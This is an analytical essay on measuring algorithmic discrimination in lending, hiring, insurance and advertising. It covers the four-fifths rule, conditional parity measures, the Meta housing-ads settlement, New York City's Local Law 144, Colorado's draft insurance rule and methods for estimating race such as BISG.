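In 2015 Feldman and colleagues proposed a measure for computer scientists that labelled a data set as having "disparate impact" if the ratio of selection rates was 0.8 or less. Watkins and Chen object that this uses the name of a whole body of law for one optional calculation in the first step of the legal analysis. The regulators had written only that a low ratio would generally count as evidence, and only in employment.

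The new measure also divided by the majority group's rate instead of the highest rate. Suppose a lender approves 50% of the majority group, and 60% and 40% of two minority groups of equal size. If a program merges the minority groups, their joint rate is 50% and the ratio is 1. An investigator following the Guidelines would divide 40% by 60% and get 0.67.

In February 2022 Watkins and Chen examined seven software tools for measuring fairness and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas also applied it to other measures, including false positive rates. The documentation for Audit-AI called the four-fifths ratio a legal requirement enforced by the EEOC. Fairlearn, which accounted for more than half of the downloads they counted, was the exception. But they found a data scientist who, seeing no threshold in Fairlearn, borrowed the 80% figure from another tool. Fairlearn's *Common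 fairness metrics* now warns readers about misuse of the four-fifths rule.

Some researchers still overstate the legal status of the four-fifths rule. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. Even Chien and colleagues, who criticise the attention the rule gets, write that the Supreme Court endorsed it in *Griggs*. But the Court decided that case in 1971, before the Californian guidance on the rule was issued.

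The error affects how people build systems. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who test a model, remove the variables that contribute to a disparity, and rebuild it until it passes. This search may turn up an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, but a model that approved people at random would also pass. A developer could even improve the result without changing the model, by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data.

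A low ratio is still a useful reason to investigate. The ratio does not depend on past judgements of who was qualified, so it can reveal a problem that biased performance reviews would hide. However, a lender may have a good defence with a ratio of 0.70 or lose with one of 0.85.

### The practice and the people compared

Under US law, claimants must usually identify the practice that caused a disparity, and an overall impact ratio can lead them to the wrong one. Suppose the lender makes its decisions in two stages. A score passes 330 of the 600 applicants from group A and 216 of the 400 from group B. Staff then check the documents of those who passed and approve 300 from A and 140 from B. The score passes 55% of group A and 54% of group B, so it contributes almost nothing to the gap. The document check approves 91% of the group A applicants who reach it but only 65% of those from group B,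 so a claimant who blamed the score would be challenging the wrong practice.

The choice of comparison group can also change the result. Suppose the lender advertises in group B's neighbourhoods, attracts 200 more applicants from B and approves 20 of them. More people in group B get loans, but the group's approval rate falls from 35% to 27%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.53. A lender that discouraged weaker candidates in group B from applying could improve its ratio without approving anyone new, and the Guidelines recognise both possibilities.

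Sometimes there is no obvious pool of applicants. Raghavan and Kim give the example of software that searches a recruitment platform and recommends ten people, none of whom has applied. The comparison might cover everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or only those with suitable qualifications. A company that tests its own software can choose the group that gives the most favorable result. Watkins and Chen similarly ask whether New York firefighters who serve Brooklyn should be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Courts have settled such questions by looking at the facts of each case and the history of the statute.

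### Comparing applicants with similar incomes

To test for conditional parity, the lender could compare applicants with similar incomes. Suppose that income explains its decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income, approved | 270 of 450 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Low income, approved | 30 of 150 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| All applicants, approved | 300 of 600 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |

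The gap disappears within each income band. The overall gap arises because 75% of group A's applicants have high incomes, compared with 37.5% of group B's. If the two groups had the same mix of incomes, the lender would approve them at the same rate.

Whether comparing people with similar incomes helps the lender depends on what the claimant is challenging. If she says the lender's use of postcodes disadvantages group B, the comparison makes sense, because otherwise the effect of income could be mistaken for the effect of postcode. If she is challenging the use of income itself, the comparison removes the effect she is complaining about, and the lender would still have to justify using income.

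Regulators rely on comparisons of this kind. In 2021, New York's financial regulator reported on complaints that the Apple Card's credit decisions discriminated against women. Chien and colleagues describe how the regulator used regression analysis, which estimates the difference between groups while holding other factors constant, and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. But a regression that holds credit scores constant cannot show whether the scores carry past discrimination forward.

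That problem arose in a case against SafeRent, which screens tenants for landlords. Black and Hispanic renters argued that its use of credit scores disadvantaged them because of historical discrimination. They also argued that the scores poorly predicted the risk posed by tenants with housing vouchers, since a voucher guarantees the landlord monthly rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its screening, particularly of voucher holders. The settlement did not decide whether credit scores were justified, but the argument about vouchers is a good one, because a factor that is legitimate for most applicants may have little relevance to others.

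Sargeant and Magnusson suggest asking whether a factor would belong in a true model of the outcome. Hair length may correlate with sex, but there is no reason to think it affects whether someone repays a loan. A postcode can predict flood risk well for home insurance, but it should have no bearing on a student's merit in a university application.

Income passes this test easily because people repay loans from it, whatever made it high or low. If group B earns less because employers have discriminated against its members, a lender that relies on income extends the effects of that discrimination, but it also avoids making loans that people cannot afford. There is therefore a strong case for using income in some form, but a weaker one for using a particular income band. Someone just below the band's cutoff may be able to afford a small loan, and the lender might predict repayment better by comparing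 income with the monthly payment.

### Why fairness under EU law resists automation

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that EU discrimination law cannot be reduced to a test that software applies by itself. Judges decide in each case whom a rule affects, which group it disadvantages, whom to compare that group with, whether the harm is serious enough, and what evidence is relevant. The answers can vary with a country's history and the kind of harm. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and consider its flexibility deliberate and valuable. A developer who programs a fixed threshold takes over a decision that courts and regulators have the democratic authority to make.

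Their practical proposal is for systems to produce standard statistics that judges can interpret. They recommend a measure called conditional demographic disparity. For people who share attributes R, such as an income band, let D<sub>R</sub> be the protected group's share of those refused and A<sub>R</sub> its share of those approved. There is a disparity if

**D<sub>R</sub> > A<sub>R</sub>**

Across all applicants, group B makes up 46% of the lender's refusals (260 of 560) but only 32% of its approvals (140 of 440). Among high-income applicants, B makes up 25% of both refusals and approvals, and among low-income applicants it makes up 62.5% of both. The disparity disappears within each income group, as it did when we compared approval rates.

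Wachter and colleagues prefer this to a test they find implicit in some EU cases, under which a protected group must make up most of the people disadvantaged and a minority of those who benefit. The test worked fairly well for women, who are about half the population, but it fails to protect smaller groups. Group B would not meet it because it accounts for only 46% of refusals. In a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees, a policy that harmed all ten Black employees would not meet the test if it also harmed ten white employees.

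Wachter and colleagues' main illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In data from six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. When the researchers averaged the departments' figures, weighting each department by its number of applicants, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected.

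The average hides a gap in department A, which admitted 89 of 108 women (82%) and 512 of 825 men (62%). Wachter and colleagues attribute the variation between departments to chance, but a significance test on these figures gives a z of about 4.2, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap in department A. A court would also need to know why competition for places varied so much between departments, but conditioning on department takes that variation as given.

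The choice of R is therefore as important as the calculation, because a lender could choose factors that make a disparity disappear. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that companies will gain influence over legal decisions because only they have the data and expertise to produce the statistics. One safeguard would be to report the disparity with and without each condition and let the court decide which conditions are legitimate.

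Their argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it opposes only automating the conclusion that a disparity is lawful. A lender could still automatically measure disparities and raise an alarm when one grows.

### Conditional estimation parity

Sargeant and Magnusson concentrate instead on a model's mistakes. Their formula, which they call conditional estimation parity, compares the model's estimate p̂ of a person's chance of repaying with the true probability p. It requires that

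**E[p̂ − p | group, legitimate factors] = E[p̂ − p | legitimate factors]**

where E means the average among people who share the characteristics listed after the bar.

This can reveal a problem that conditional parity misses. Suppose that, in the lender's high-income band, 315 of the 450 people in group A would repay (70%) and 120 of the 150 in group B would (80%). The model's average estimate is 70% for both groups, and the lender approves 60% of each. Conditional parity holds, but the model underestimates group B's repayment rate by 10 percentage points. Even if everyone approved repaid, the lender would refuse 45 of the 315 creditworthy applicants in group A (14%) and 30 of the 120 in group B (25%).

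The gap between two groups' average estimates equals the true gap plus the gap in the model's average errors. If there is no true gap among people with the same legitimate characteristics, conditional estimation parity is the same as conditional parity of the model's estimates. If there is a true gap, forcing the estimates to be equal would introduce an error. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that this could itself harm a protected group.

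The link to UK law is their view that a lender is responsible for errors caused by its modelling, but not for the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect model. They do not think every modelling error should make a lender liable. If the errors disadvantaged a protected group enough to require a justification, a court would examine what the lender had done to find and reduce them.

They apply the idea to the Finnish credit case. The company scored the applicant by how common bad credit records were among people who shared his sex, first language, age or place of residence, and did not consider his income or finances. The tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim but held that the company had to assess the individual. Relevant factors would have included income, spending, debts, assets and type of employment.

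The tribunal then considered the characteristics separately. The company had no evidence that where an individual lived showed whether they could repay. Using first language would in effect separate people by ethnicity. Age might be relevant for young people with little credit history, but not in the way this score used it. Sex was unacceptable because EU law prohibited it as an actuarial factor in financial services. Sargeant and Magnusson conclude that, because the tribunal recognised no legitimate difference between these groups, the differences in their scores were estimation errors.

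That conclusion combines two separate questions. The tribunal decided that the company could not lawfully rely on a difference between men and women, but this does not show that their true repayment rates were equal. If women did repay more often, a model that used sex could estimate both groups' rates accurately, and so satisfy estimation parity, while still discriminating directly. Estimation parity is therefore better suited to finding errors that could support a claim of indirect discrimination than to detecting direct discrimination.

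It is also hard to calculate. A lender can use the repayment rate among a group's approved applicants to estimate the group's average probability of repaying, but not an individual's. Even the group estimate may be wrong, because the applicants the lender refused may differ from those it approved. Raghavan and Kim point out that a developer can compare predictions with known outcomes before launch, but the result is reliable only if the recorded outcomes are accurate and future applicants resemble the people in the data.

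Sargeant and Magnusson present their framework as theoretical and limited to the UK and similar legal systems. When they wrote, they knew of no reported UK judgment on algorithmic discrimination in a comparable setting. Estimation parity also would not determine whether using a model is proportionate, because an accurate model can still do more harm than its purpose justifies.

### Small and intersecting groups

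Comparing combined groups, such as women in A and men in B, quickly reduces the number of people in each group. If a lender approves 60 of 100 people in one combined group and 40 of 100 in another, z is about 2.8. If it approves 12 of 20 and 8 of 20 instead, the approval rates are unchanged but z is only about 1.3.

Dividing a group can also hide a clear disparity. Suppose the lender splits group B's 400 applicants into 20 subgroups of 20 and has approved seven people in each. Compared with group A's 300 approvals out of 600, each subgroup has a z of about 1.3, which is not significant, but group B as a whole has a z of 4.7. Wachter and colleagues describe a similar "divide and conquer" tactic for the majority-based test used in some EU cases. The lender should therefore report results for the whole group as well as its subgroups.

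Testing many groups also causes false alarms. If a lender makes 20 independent comparisons and none involves a real difference, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. It can compensate by requiring a 0.25% level for each comparison, which needs a z of about 3, but then the difference between 60 and 40 approvals out of 100 is no longer significant. For small groups, it is often better to combine data from several periods and look for a consistent pattern, provided the system has not changed over those periods.

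The law may not recognise every group that a statistician can define. In *Parris* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a combination of age and sexual orientation could not establish discrimination if neither characteristic did so separately. Some US courts have accepted claims by Black women that did not depend on discrimination against all women or all Black people. A lender should investigate a disadvantage to a combined group even if its members could not bring a claim on that basis.

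### Harm to an individual

A disparity between groups does not show which of the refused applicants a fair system would have approved. Many of the 260 people the lender refused in group B would not have repaid, and any sensible lender might have refused them.

Barach proposes finding the people affected by scoring each applicant twice, the second time with protected characteristics and close proxies replaced by those of the more successful group. If the decision changes, the software flags it for review. In a test on US census records, an income above $50,000 stood in for selection by an employer. Reviewing 5% of the decisions found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership.

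These results are less impressive than they look, because Barach defines a harmed applicant as someone whose decision changes in this same test. The method also misses any proxy that is not on the list. It could provide useful evidence that a system treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, but it is less suited to detecting indirect discrimination. For example, the résumé software gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment history, and changing a rejected woman's recorded sex to male might not alter her score. To see whether the penalty harmed her, an analyst would have to remove it and keep her sex the same.

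A claimant may need this kind of evidence even after proving a disadvantage to her group. In *Essop*, the case about the civil service test, the UK Supreme Court said the employer could defeat an individual's claim by showing that the claimant had failed for an unrelated reason, such as arriving late or not finishing the test.

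## Meeting a number fixed by a rule or settlement

Courts have avoided fixing a level of disparity that counts as discrimination, but some authorities write a measure into a rule or settlement. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets that the company's housing ads had to meet. New York City requires employers to publish an impact ratio but sets no minimum ratio. Colorado has proposed thresholds that would require life insurers to investigate further.

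### Housing ads on Facebook

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's software picks which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the software's selection relied on traits such as race and sex and skewed the audience for housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

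The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System to bring the audience that saw a housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it. The agreement did not specify how much closer. The two sides had until the end of 2022 to agree on targets, or the whole agreement would have lapsed. After a short extension, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) notified the court of the targets on 9 January. The targets therefore came from negotiation between the government and Meta, not from the Fair Housing Act or a court's reading of it.

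The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group to whom Meta shows the housing ad. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 62% of the actual one, the variance is 12 percentage points. For any number of groups, the formula is

**variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|**

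where Σ means adding up the differences for all the groups. The result is the share of the ad's displays that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match.

For race, the calculation uses four categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Suppose their shares of the eligible audience are 15%, 20%, 55% and 10%, and their shares of the actual audience are 9%, 18%, 63% and 10%. The variance is half the sum of the differences (6 + 2 + 8 + 0), or 8 percentage points, which is within the looser of the settlement's two limits. But eligible Black users see the ad only about half as often as eligible white users. A limit in percentage points allows large proportional losses for small groups because those losses amount to few points.

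The shares also count impressions, or displays of an ad, rather than people. Meta weights each user in the eligible audience by the number of ads they saw in the past month. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but each man saw 60 ads and each woman saw 40, the baseline is 60% male. An ad that gives men 60% of its impressions then has a variance of zero. The definition of fairness therefore includes any imbalance in how many ads people normally see.

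The settlement limits variance to 10 points for most ads and to 5 points for a smaller share. The table shows the targets for housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results from the outside reviewer Guidehouse's 2023 and 2024 *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports. The targets for ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower.

| Share of ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
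|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 points | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5 points | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10 points | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5 points | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

To meet these targets, Meta adjusts the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Its software bids on the advertiser's behalf, and an ad's chance of winning depends on the bid, the user's predicted response and the ad's quality. The Variance Reduction System periodically measures the ad's audience so far and raises or lowers later bids to reduce the variance. It predicts which adjustment will do this from a numerical summary of the user, without receiving the user's race or sex.

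If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the cause and say how it would fix the problem, but it would not have been fined automatically. After two consecutive misses, either side could have started a formal dispute process, and the government would have had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court.

### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, recalculated the results for each period and got exactly the same figures as Meta. This confirmed Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and ran no ads of its own, so it could do little to check whether the totals were right.

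Guidehouse tested Meta's method on invented data. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can identify individual users. In Guidehouse's first test, the noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads within the 5-point limit from 54% to 33%. For one ad, 30 runs on the same data gave variances ranging from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average the noise made Meta's results look worse, so it is not a reason to doubt that the company met its targets, but it makes the measured variance of any single ad unreliable.

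### What independent tests found

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by buying ads as ordinary customers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and once without the label. Each version ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the two went to separate lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label, so the researchers used ads for other products and services, including a hair product, golf and two universities. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure delivery by race and half to measure delivery by sex.

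Without the system, the variance by race was above 10 points in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10 points in all 18 and below 5 in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction, because it was already below 5 points for 15 of the 18 ads without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on, which tends to make those ads look closer to the baseline than they were. Even so, the results are good evidence that the system moved the audiences of very different ads towards a similar racial mix.

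With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without anyone gaining. The study used small budgets and no real housing ads, so the cost for a large landlord could be quite different.

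Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*), but the settlement's targets did not apply to those ads. Imana and colleagues found that Black users made up 60–65% of the hair-product ad's audience when it had no label. The share fell to 43–44% when they labelled the ad as housing, but only to 55–60% when they labelled it as employment or credit. They tested only one ad in this way, but the result is the best evidence in the case for binding targets, because what Meta described as the same system changed the audience much less where no target applied.

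### Gaps in the measure

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn based on the same research, gives an example of what counting impressions can hide. If Meta shows an ad for a home once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half of the impressions. If the baseline is also evenly split, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have learned about the home.

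The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Meta could leave 19% of the larger housing ads above the 10-point limit for race, and the settlement did not restrict how far above it they could be. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using data on 32,867 political ads, which they assumed had a similar range of sizes to housing ads. If Meta exempted the largest 19%, the limit would not cover about 79% of all impressions. They do not claim that Meta did this, but it would be consistent with the reviewer's published percentages.

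The measure covers only sex and estimated race, but the government's complaint also alleged discrimination based on religion, disability, family status and national origin. It does not cover combinations of sex and race, such as Black women.

Most of these gaps have fairly simple remedies. Regulators could count the people reached instead of impressions, set separate targets for small and large ads, and require that the total audience not shrink. Ebadolahi adds that the goal should not depend on how the platform delivered ads in the past, which would rule out the current baseline.

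Imana and colleagues also tried a different design, splitting a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, and the method requires someone to sort users by race and sex. Meta forbids advertisers from targeting housing ads by sex, so it would have to do the sorting itself, which raises a legal question about disparate treatment that its present system partly avoids. Still, the experiment shows that the extra cost came from Meta's design and that balancing the audience does not require it.

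### The end of court oversight

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Meta's duty to run the system and the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations both applied only until then. In July 2026, the page on which Austin had announced each stage of the work still had no entry later than December 2023 and no information on whether Meta would keep the system. The U.S. Department of Justice had last updated its case page in January 2025, and the latest results there are for August 2024. It is unclear whether the system still operates as it did, or whether Meta met its targets in the settlement's last 22 months.

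The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads, but it contains no 10-point limit. The settlement included no finding that Meta had broken the law, so it did not establish that an ad with a variance of 9 points is lawful or that one with 11 is unlawful.

### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes a calculation but sets no target for the result. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city.

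The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the measure in its rules. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The measure does not include age or disability. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

The median score may be far from the cut-off an employer uses. An employer that interviews only the few highest scorers could publish a ratio of 1 and still interview mostly men.

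Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a figure of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use that figure as evidence in a discrimination claim. The fines are for failing to audit, publish or notify. They are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

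Few employers seem to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, describes how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this definition, and need not publish its reasons if it decides that the tool does not. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The audited tools may have produced unusually equal results across groups, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

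The city did little to test those decisions. New York State's comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether software played a part.

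### Colorado's proposed test for insurers

A 2021 Colorado statute forbids insurers from using external consumer data, or models that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability and several other traits. External data can include credit histories, shopping habits and court records. The legislature left the details to the state's Division of Insurance, which adopted governance rules for life insurers in 2023. The rules require insurers to oversee and document their models and test them for unfair discrimination, but set no numerical standard.

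In September 2023 the division published a draft rule that would have supplied one. A life insurer would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address. It would then use regression analysis to compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for white applicants, controlling for factors such as age, sex, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy. If a gap was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which external data contributed to it and correct the problem. A similar test would apply to premiums, with a threshold of 5%.

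Under the draft, an insurer that approved 80% of white applicants and 74% of otherwise similar Black applicants would have to investigate if it had enough applicants for the gap to be statistically significant. An insurer that approved 95% of white applicants and 90.5% of otherwise similar Black applicants would not have to investigate, although it refused Black applicants almost twice as often.

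The division had not adopted the testing rule by October 2025, when it extended its governance rules to car and health insurers. There are therefore no results to show whether the thresholds would work. The draft is still a useful model because it treats the number as a reason to look for a cause, which is closer to how courts use statistics than a simple pass or fail would be.

### For and against a fixed number

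The main advantage of a fixed number is certainty. Meta's engineers knew what they had to achieve and by when, and did not have to predict how a judge would weigh a disparity against a business need. Outsiders can also check a published formula. Imana and colleagues could criticise the settlement's measure precisely only because the parties had published it. A number also makes it harder for a company to claim progress without showing any. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* presented the deal as a new standard for addressing discrimination through machine learning, and the results for housing ads partly support that view.

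The main objection is that organisations will meet the measure at the expense of its purpose. The housing settlement was meant to give people a fair chance of learning about homes, but the variance formula compares only shares. If Meta showed an ad to half as many people in every group, the variance would not change. This could happen without bad faith by anyone at the company, because software that adjusts bids to reduce variance is not designed to preserve anything else. A second requirement, such as a minimum number of people reached in each group, would address this better than a stricter limit on variance.

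A fixed number can also become outdated. Meta's targets stopped rising in December 2023, and by the following summer the company was exceeding those in the table by 3 to 8 percentage points. The government could not tighten the targets without Meta's agreement or a court order. A rule that set a date to review the number would keep some pressure on the company, though it would give engineers less certainty about what they had to build.

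The Office of Legal Counsel also objects on constitutional grounds, arguing that pressure to remove racial disparities leads employers to discriminate. A target expressed in racial shares applies that pressure more directly than a general duty does. A threshold that triggers an investigation is easier to defend, because the organisation can respond by finding a faulty variable or justifying the practice. But investigations require staff and expertise, and New York's experience suggests that a regulator without them will learn little from the numbers it collects.

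## Obtaining data on protected groups

Measuring disparity requires knowing who belongs to which group, but often nobody has recorded this information. An organisation can ask people, look them up in official records, estimate their group from other information, or test its system on a separate sample of people whose group it knows. Each method introduces its own errors, and privacy and discrimination law limit when an organisation may use it.

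### Asking, looking up and sampling

Asking is usually the best way to learn how people describe themselves, but some will not answer, and those who do may be unrepresentative. Suppose the lender surveys its 1,000 applicants after deciding on their loans, and everyone in group A replies. In group B, 130 of the 140 people it approved reply, but only 130 of the 260 it refused. The lender approved 50% of the respondents in each group, so the survey data don't show the actual 15-point gap. Asking before the decision avoids this problem, as long as the answers stay hidden from whoever decides.

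A person's own answer may also differ from how others see them. Employers originally filled in the EEOC's workforce reports by looking at their staff, and the agency began to prefer self-identification only in 2005 (EEOC, 2026). If a manager discriminates based on appearance, the manager's impression may matter more than the worker's own answer.

Official records sometimes list people's race or other protected traits. North Carolina's voter file includes race, and Imana and colleagues used it to send test ads to racially balanced audiences. But voter files cover only registered voters, and matching people to them by name and address fails for many who have moved.

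With a separate test sample, the lender would not have to collect anything about real applicants. It could recruit volunteers who state their ethnicity and agree to be scored as if they had applied. The volunteers may not resemble its applicants, though, and such samples tend to be small. With 60 volunteers from group A and 40 from group B, a 15-point gap in approval rates would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the lender could not rule out equal rates.

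### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American analysts who lack data on race often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Meta's estimates for its housing ads were of this general kind. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two groups, Black and white:

1. **Look up the surname.** Census tables give the racial make-up of people with each common surname. Of the people with this one, 40% are Black and 60% are white.
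2. **Look up the home area.** Suppose that 3 in every 100,000 Black residents of the country live in this area, and 1 in every 100,000 white residents. The area is three times as common among Black residents.
3. **Multiply, then rescale.** The result is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. Dividing each by their total of 1.8 makes the probabilities add up to one, and the probability that the person is Black is 1.2/1.8, or two in three.

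In general,

**P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)**

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

In a country with 40 million Black and 200 million white residents, the area in this example would have 1,200 Black and 2,000 white residents, making it 37.5% Black. Living there raises the estimate even though the area isn't mostly Black, because its Black share is well above the national share of about 17%. An analyst who multiplied the surname percentages by the area's racial mix would count the national mix twice and get only 29%.

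Real estimates cover more groups. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) gives the example of a person named Diaz in a Californian postcode, who has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white.

BISG assumes that, within each racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. This is doubtful for a category as broad as Asian, because people with Vietnamese and Indian surnames may cluster in different neighbourhoods. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) addresses the problem by using state voter files to learn which surnames are common in which places. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census data that BISG uses often undercount minority groups and omit many minority surnames because they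 are rare. No version of BISG can help with disability or sexual orientation, which surnames and addresses barely predict.

### How estimation errors distort a disparity

Analysts often use a 50% cut-off to turn the probabilities into labels, so they would label the person in the example Black. Of 300 people with the same estimate, about 100 would be white, but analysts using the cut-off would count all 300 as Black.

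Suppose group A is white, group B is Black, and the lender's applicants come from two districts. In the east, 300 applicants each have a two-in-three probability of being Black, and 200 of them are Black. In the west, 700 applicants each have a two-in-seven probability of being Black, and 200 of them are Black. The cut-off labels everyone in the east Black and everyone in the west white.

If the lender approves 35% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants in both districts, it approves 120 of the 300 people in the east (40%) and 320 of the 700 in the west (about 46%). The gap between the districts is less than 6 points, while the gap between Black and white applicants is 15. Comparing districts instead of racial groups therefore gives an impact ratio of 0.875 instead of 0.70, enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

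The error can also go the other way. Suppose the lender approves 30% of applicants in the east and 50% in the west, whatever their race. The true approval rates are then 40% for Black applicants and about 47% for white applicants, but the cut-off produces an estimated gap of 20 points.

Two common methods avoid the cut-off. Fractional counting counts the person in the example as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. Alternatively, an analyst can draw a straight line through the districts' approval rates and extend it to find the rates where the probability of being Black would be 0% and 100%.

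| Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Approval depends only on race | Approval depends only on district |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| 50% cut-off | 5.7 | 20.0 |
| Fractional counting | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| Straight line | 15.0 | 52.5 |

If race and district both disadvantage the same group, the true gap lies between the results of the last two methods. Elzayn and colleagues used this to bound the disparity in tax audits between 2.9 and 4.7, a range that shows how much the choice of method can affect the estimate even in a very large data set.

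McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) explain in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that errors in BISG are often correlated with the outcome under study, which generally makes racial gaps look smaller than they are. Their correction compares people with different surnames who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded ways. It assumes that, among such people, surnames are related to the outcome only through race. They tested it on North Carolina voters, whose race is on file, and it cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

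That is a large improvement, but it comes from a best case and concerns party membership rather than loans. The assumption is plausible for a credit model that never receives applicants' names. It fails if a loan officer sees a name and reacts to it, which is something an investigator might want to detect.

An estimate can be good enough for totals but a poor basis for deciding how to treat one person. If a lender gave extra help to everyone labelled Black in the east, a third of that help would go to white applicants, and half of the lender's Black applicants would get none because they live in the west.

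### Sensitive data under Article 4a

In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a lender can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules. Estimating ethnicity probably falls under the ban too, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait.

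Article 9 has an exception for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and someone who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse. Another exception, in Article 9(2)(g), allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, is meant to be such a law. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest.

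The AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, in Article 10(5). *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses that provision in light of a conflict between data protection and non-discrimination law. Article 4a replaces Article 10(5) and also covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore test it on its own customers without relying on the supplier. But an employer testing a hand-written rule would generally need another legal basis, because the Act does not cover such software.

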